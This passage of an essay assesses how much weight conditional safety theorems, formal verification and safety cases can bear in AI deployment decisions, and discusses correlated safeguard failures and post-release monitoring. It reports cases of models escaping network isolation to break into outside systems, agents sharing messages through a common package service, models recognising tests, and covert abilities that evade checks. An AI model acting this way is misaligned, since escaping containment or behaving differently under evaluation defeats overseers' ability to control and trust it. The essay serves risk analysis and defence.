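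The chance that the proof is wrong has to be estimated from different evidence. Ord and colleagues reported that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and argued that the true rate of serious flaws is much higher, at one in 1,000 or more. Even that may be too low for theorems in machine learning papers, given that the steering theorem is missing a factor of 2 and its corollary has a condition reversed. Computer-checked proofs can almost eliminate doubt about the proof, but they don't reduce doubt about whether the assumptions are true.

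For many assumptions, such as what attackers will try next year, there is no good data, so any probability that the assumption is false is a guess. Putting a single guess into a formula gives it an authority it doesn't deserve. A team that quotes the bound as the risk is also guessing, since it in effect assumes there is no chance that the assumption is false. It is better to try a range of guesses. The table gives the total risk for each when the bound is one in a million.

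| Doubt about the assumptions | Fails 1% of the time if false | Fails 10% | Fails 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

A company that can accept a 1% risk gets the same answer under nine of the twelve combinations, so it doesn't need to settle which of those nine is right. If the company can accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk, it should not rely on this guarantee, because even the most favourable combination barely meets that level.

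The right-hand column applies to attackers, because they look for a false assumption and then use it every time, whereas ordinary users come across one by accident.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) explains that whether this works depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

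Even a small overlap in when the safeguards fail can invalidate the calculation. If a shared condition defeats all ten safeguards and is present 1% of the time, the chance of harm is at least 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent safeguards.

Suppose a company steers a model towards refusing harmful requests and also runs a linear probe on its hidden representations to flag them. Each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. But both safeguards depend on harmful requests differing from harmless ones along a single direction. If there is a 4% chance that this assumption is false, and both fail when it is, then both fail at least 4% of the time. Replacing the probe with an independent safeguard that fails 20% of the time would reduce the joint risk to 1%. A much less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better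 addition if it relies on different assumptions.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, a research model got past the controls that were supposed to keep it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and the same service gave them a route to the internet. One shared component therefore defeated both the separation between agents and the separation from the internet, which look independent on a diagram.

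Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as models colluding with each other or pretending to share their developers' goals. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision shared nearly all their weaknesses. Representation engineering, which includes steering, was vulnerable only to models that learn to deceive early in training and to alignment training that generalises in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai suggest pairing it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, because debate handles early deception better.

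The general warning is convincing, but the entry for representation engineering looks too favourable. Dung and Mai write that there is no evidence of significant performance losses, but Wolf and colleagues and Raj both measured losses. Dung and Mai also expect the technique to work on systems of any ability, because it detects the circuits that drive a behaviour. The steering that moved a third of test questions the wrong way had evidently not detected those circuits. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their ticks and crosses are judgements rather than measurements. A cross also doesn't show how likely a condition is, so nobody can put the comparison directly into the formula.

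### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs. It has three components: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does. In the formula, the verifier supplies $P(X\mid A)$, and $A$ holds only if the world model and the specification are both right.

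Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the most important cases. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does in a human body. Supporters can reply that a world model may err on the side of caution. A machine that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no model of the body, but it can't make anything new.

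This loss of performance is a weakness of the approach. Dung and Mai point out that a mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out failure, because the formal definition of safety may be too narrow or the safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use. They expect the second problem for Scientist AI, the plan that led to the theorem on dangerous Predictors. Under that plan, the system would explain and predict but not act. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance, but that publicly funded projects might.

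In 2024 the British agency ARIA began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. AI has since made proofs far easier to write, which removes one of the plan's main obstacles. But the published results concern ordinary software, such as software libraries, and no one appears to have published a full guarantee for a general-purpose language model. The plan looks most promising where the surroundings are simple and the list of acceptable effects is short, as with a pump controller or an outgoing mail gateway.

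Other defenders of theory don't expect a proof about the deployed system. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2010s that engineers can't rely on trial and error with an AI system much more capable than people, because they may not get a second attempt. They compared the theory they wanted with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which described how a computer could play perfectly given unlimited time. No machine could run that procedure, but it clarified what practical programs were approximating. A theorem can clarify practical methods in the same way even if its assumptions are false, provided that someone tests the ideas it suggests before relying on them.

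Supporters of testing have strong evidence of a different kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. OpenAI regards this as support for releasing models in stages. It is hard to see which theorem would have predicted those failures.

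It also shows that a clean test result is itself a conditional guarantee. The earlier evaluations could bound the failure rate only if they resembled real use, and they didn't. Testing works well when failures are small, visible and reversible, and a staged release tries to keep them that way. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, Soares and Fallenstein's argument for theory is stronger, but the theory they hoped for can't yet replace testing.

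### What a safety case asks for

A company can use a theorem alongside other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces a common definition of a safety case to a 2007 standard from the UK Ministry of Defence. The standard requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid case for a given application in a given environment. It doesn't require a proof. But because the case must cover that application and environment, a theorem about a research copy of a model, or one that assumes users never attack it, can't be used unless someone argues that the difference from deployment doesn't matter.

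AI companies have adopted the idea of safety cases faster than they have put it into practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

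### What companies cite when they deploy

No published decision to deploy a frontier model appears to cite a theorem about how the model behaves. Companies rely on tests, experience with earlier models, monitoring and restrictions on what a model can access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is a clear example. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the company combines four protections: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a safety review before each new stage. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because in its view alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. Before staff use a model outside isolation, the company tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding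 work. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

Decisions about whether a model is dangerous rest on the same kinds of evidence. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

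Anthropic's reasoning is closer in form to a theorem. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight numbered claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company divides the main risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears in only a few. It treats each part as the probability of the misalignment, times the expected harm, times the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. Like the algebra in the theorem on dangerous Predictors, they are correct whatever the numbers are, so the conclusion depends on the evidence for each factor.

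That evidence is empirical and comes from experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments that deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the company's own alignment tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) uses similar evidence and also covers how well a model can keep secrets or reason without showing it. In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that such evidence gives strong reassurance about plots that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less about harmful one-off actions.

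According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the eight claims would fail if the first were false. The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to undermine the checks on their behaviour without leaving signs. An absence of alarms is reassuring only if a misbehaving model would have set one off. So the formula applies here too, and a reader should spend most of their effort on the first claim.

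Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a "very low" risk but, to its credit, rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of its argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the reason as recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, where a routine assumption had been false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Models broke into real systems in four cases. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of these cases because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

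The assumption that a safeguard is on can also be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity parts, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

Outside review of this argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed it for METR, an independent evaluator. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change, and they expect better terms in future. A reviewer who sees only the argument can find invalid steps but can't do much to check the premises.

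Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Having an answer to each item is evidence about unlisted dangers only if the company didn't design its answers around the list. For the same reason, a steering vector should be tested on prompts that weren't used to build it.

By November the question was whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had changed the misalignment risk, which Anthropic judged was still low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but complains that such judgements are "ultimately a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data without stating a rule for turning it into a rating. A theorem would supply such a rule, but only for a quantity that someone can define.

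A better understanding of models' internals might one day provide the measurements that theorems require, but that does not seem close. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving from seeking complete explanations of networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support the company's monitors, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

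Companies are right not to cite the existing theorems about model behaviour in these decisions, because none of them bounds anything like sabotage of safety research. Theorems could contribute more to the protections around a model. For example, OpenAI has built a central control that stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Before that, in an incident in September, stopping the work took two and a half hours. Engineers could try to prove that no output occurs more than 35 seconds after the order, because that claim has an exact meaning, and the proof would not depend on the model's goals.

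### When the model suspects a test

A capable model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity looked for such suspicions, and a judge scored them. The suspicion was connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

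Assumption checks have the same weakness. A thousand random queries without a violation normally show that violations affect fewer than about 0.3% of queries. But if the model recognises 950 of them as tests and behaves perfectly on those, only the other 50 are informative about real use, and the limit rises to about 6%. Even 6% is too low if the 50 it failed to recognise are the ones that look least dangerous.

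Reading the model's internals doesn't avoid the problem, because the hidden representation can encode that a prompt looks like a test. The margin measured on a test prompt may therefore differ from the margin on a real one. Replaying real requests, as OpenAI does with its coding records, makes tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use. A team can also measure the margin on live traffic and compare it with the test figure. If the two differ, the live figure is the one to use.

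### A rule of use

These considerations suggest four roles for a guarantee.

| Role | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Main evidence | The bound limits the harm itself at the deployed setting, and the total risk from the formula is acceptable |
| Supporting evidence | The bound is useful, but the remaining doubt is too large, and safeguards with different assumptions cover the rest |
| Guide to testing | The bound is too weak, or an assumption fails for some queries, but the theorem identifies something worth measuring |
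| Nothing | The bound has the wrong direction or concerns the wrong quantity, or nobody can test its assumptions |

The steering guarantee can have any of these roles, depending on the product.

The guarantee is most useful in narrow cases. Suppose a company uses a steered model to answer "allow" or "block" when staff ask to see customer records. Every answer is a single token, and the requests come from a fixed form. The company tests 3,000 random requests. In all of them, steering raises the right answer's score by at least 8 points relative to the wrong one, and the unsteered odds of a wrong answer are at most 3 to 1. The odds after steering are then at most $3e^{-8}$, which limits the chance of a wrong answer to about 0.1%. With 95% confidence, less than about 0.1% of all requests fail to meet these two conditions. If the model gets half of those wrong, they add up to 0.05 percentage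 points, for a total error rate of at most about 0.15%. If the company can accept a 1% error rate, it can use the guarantee as its main evidence.

However, the company can also measure how often the steered model is wrong directly from the same 3,000 runs, so it could reach much the same conclusion without the theorem. The theorem adds a prediction about harder requests. With a gap of 8 points, steering keeps errors below 1% only if the unsteered odds favor the wrong answer by no more than about 30 to 1. An attacker who pushes those odds to 20,000 to 1 gets the wrong answer 87% of the time, even though the margin is intact. If an attacker could take over staff accounts, the guarantee is supporting evidence at most, and the company also needs something like a limit on how many records one account can open. The company's testers can use the theorem to decide which requests to look for, since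 those with unsteered odds worse than 30 to 1 are the ones where steering may not keep errors below 1%.

For a public chatbot that writes long answers, the guarantee is only a guide to testing, because nobody has shown that the margin holds at every token. The theorem still gives the company reason to measure the worst gap rather than the average, and to try several coefficients. The company has to base its case for release on how often the chatbot complies with harmful requests, including requests from testers paid to get harmful answers from it.

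As a promise that the chatbot will remain useful, the theorem about helpfulness counts for nothing, because it gives a ceiling.

### What to monitor after release

The company should first confirm that steering is happening. It can send a few fixed requests every day and check that the scores shift by the expected amount. This would reveal within a day if an update had removed the vector or changed the coefficient, whereas the gap in Anthropic's classifier lasted for months. The company should also repeat its checks whenever the model, the numerical precision or the available tools change.

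It should then keep testing the assumptions on live requests. In the records example, that means drawing a random sample each month and measuring both the score gap and the unsteered odds. A rise in the odds could mean the requests have changed or somebody is probing the system.

The company should decide before release which results will make it withdraw the model. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the bar for such changes should be much higher. A written rule, such as one that the system stops answering if even one sampled request has a negative gap, is harder to explain away.

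Sampling is slow, however. If one request in 1,000 violates the assumption, a monthly sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including a violation, and the cumulative chance reaches 95% only after six months. An attacker who finds the weakness on the first day can use it throughout those months, so the company also needs alarms for the harm itself, such as one account opening hundreds of records in an hour.
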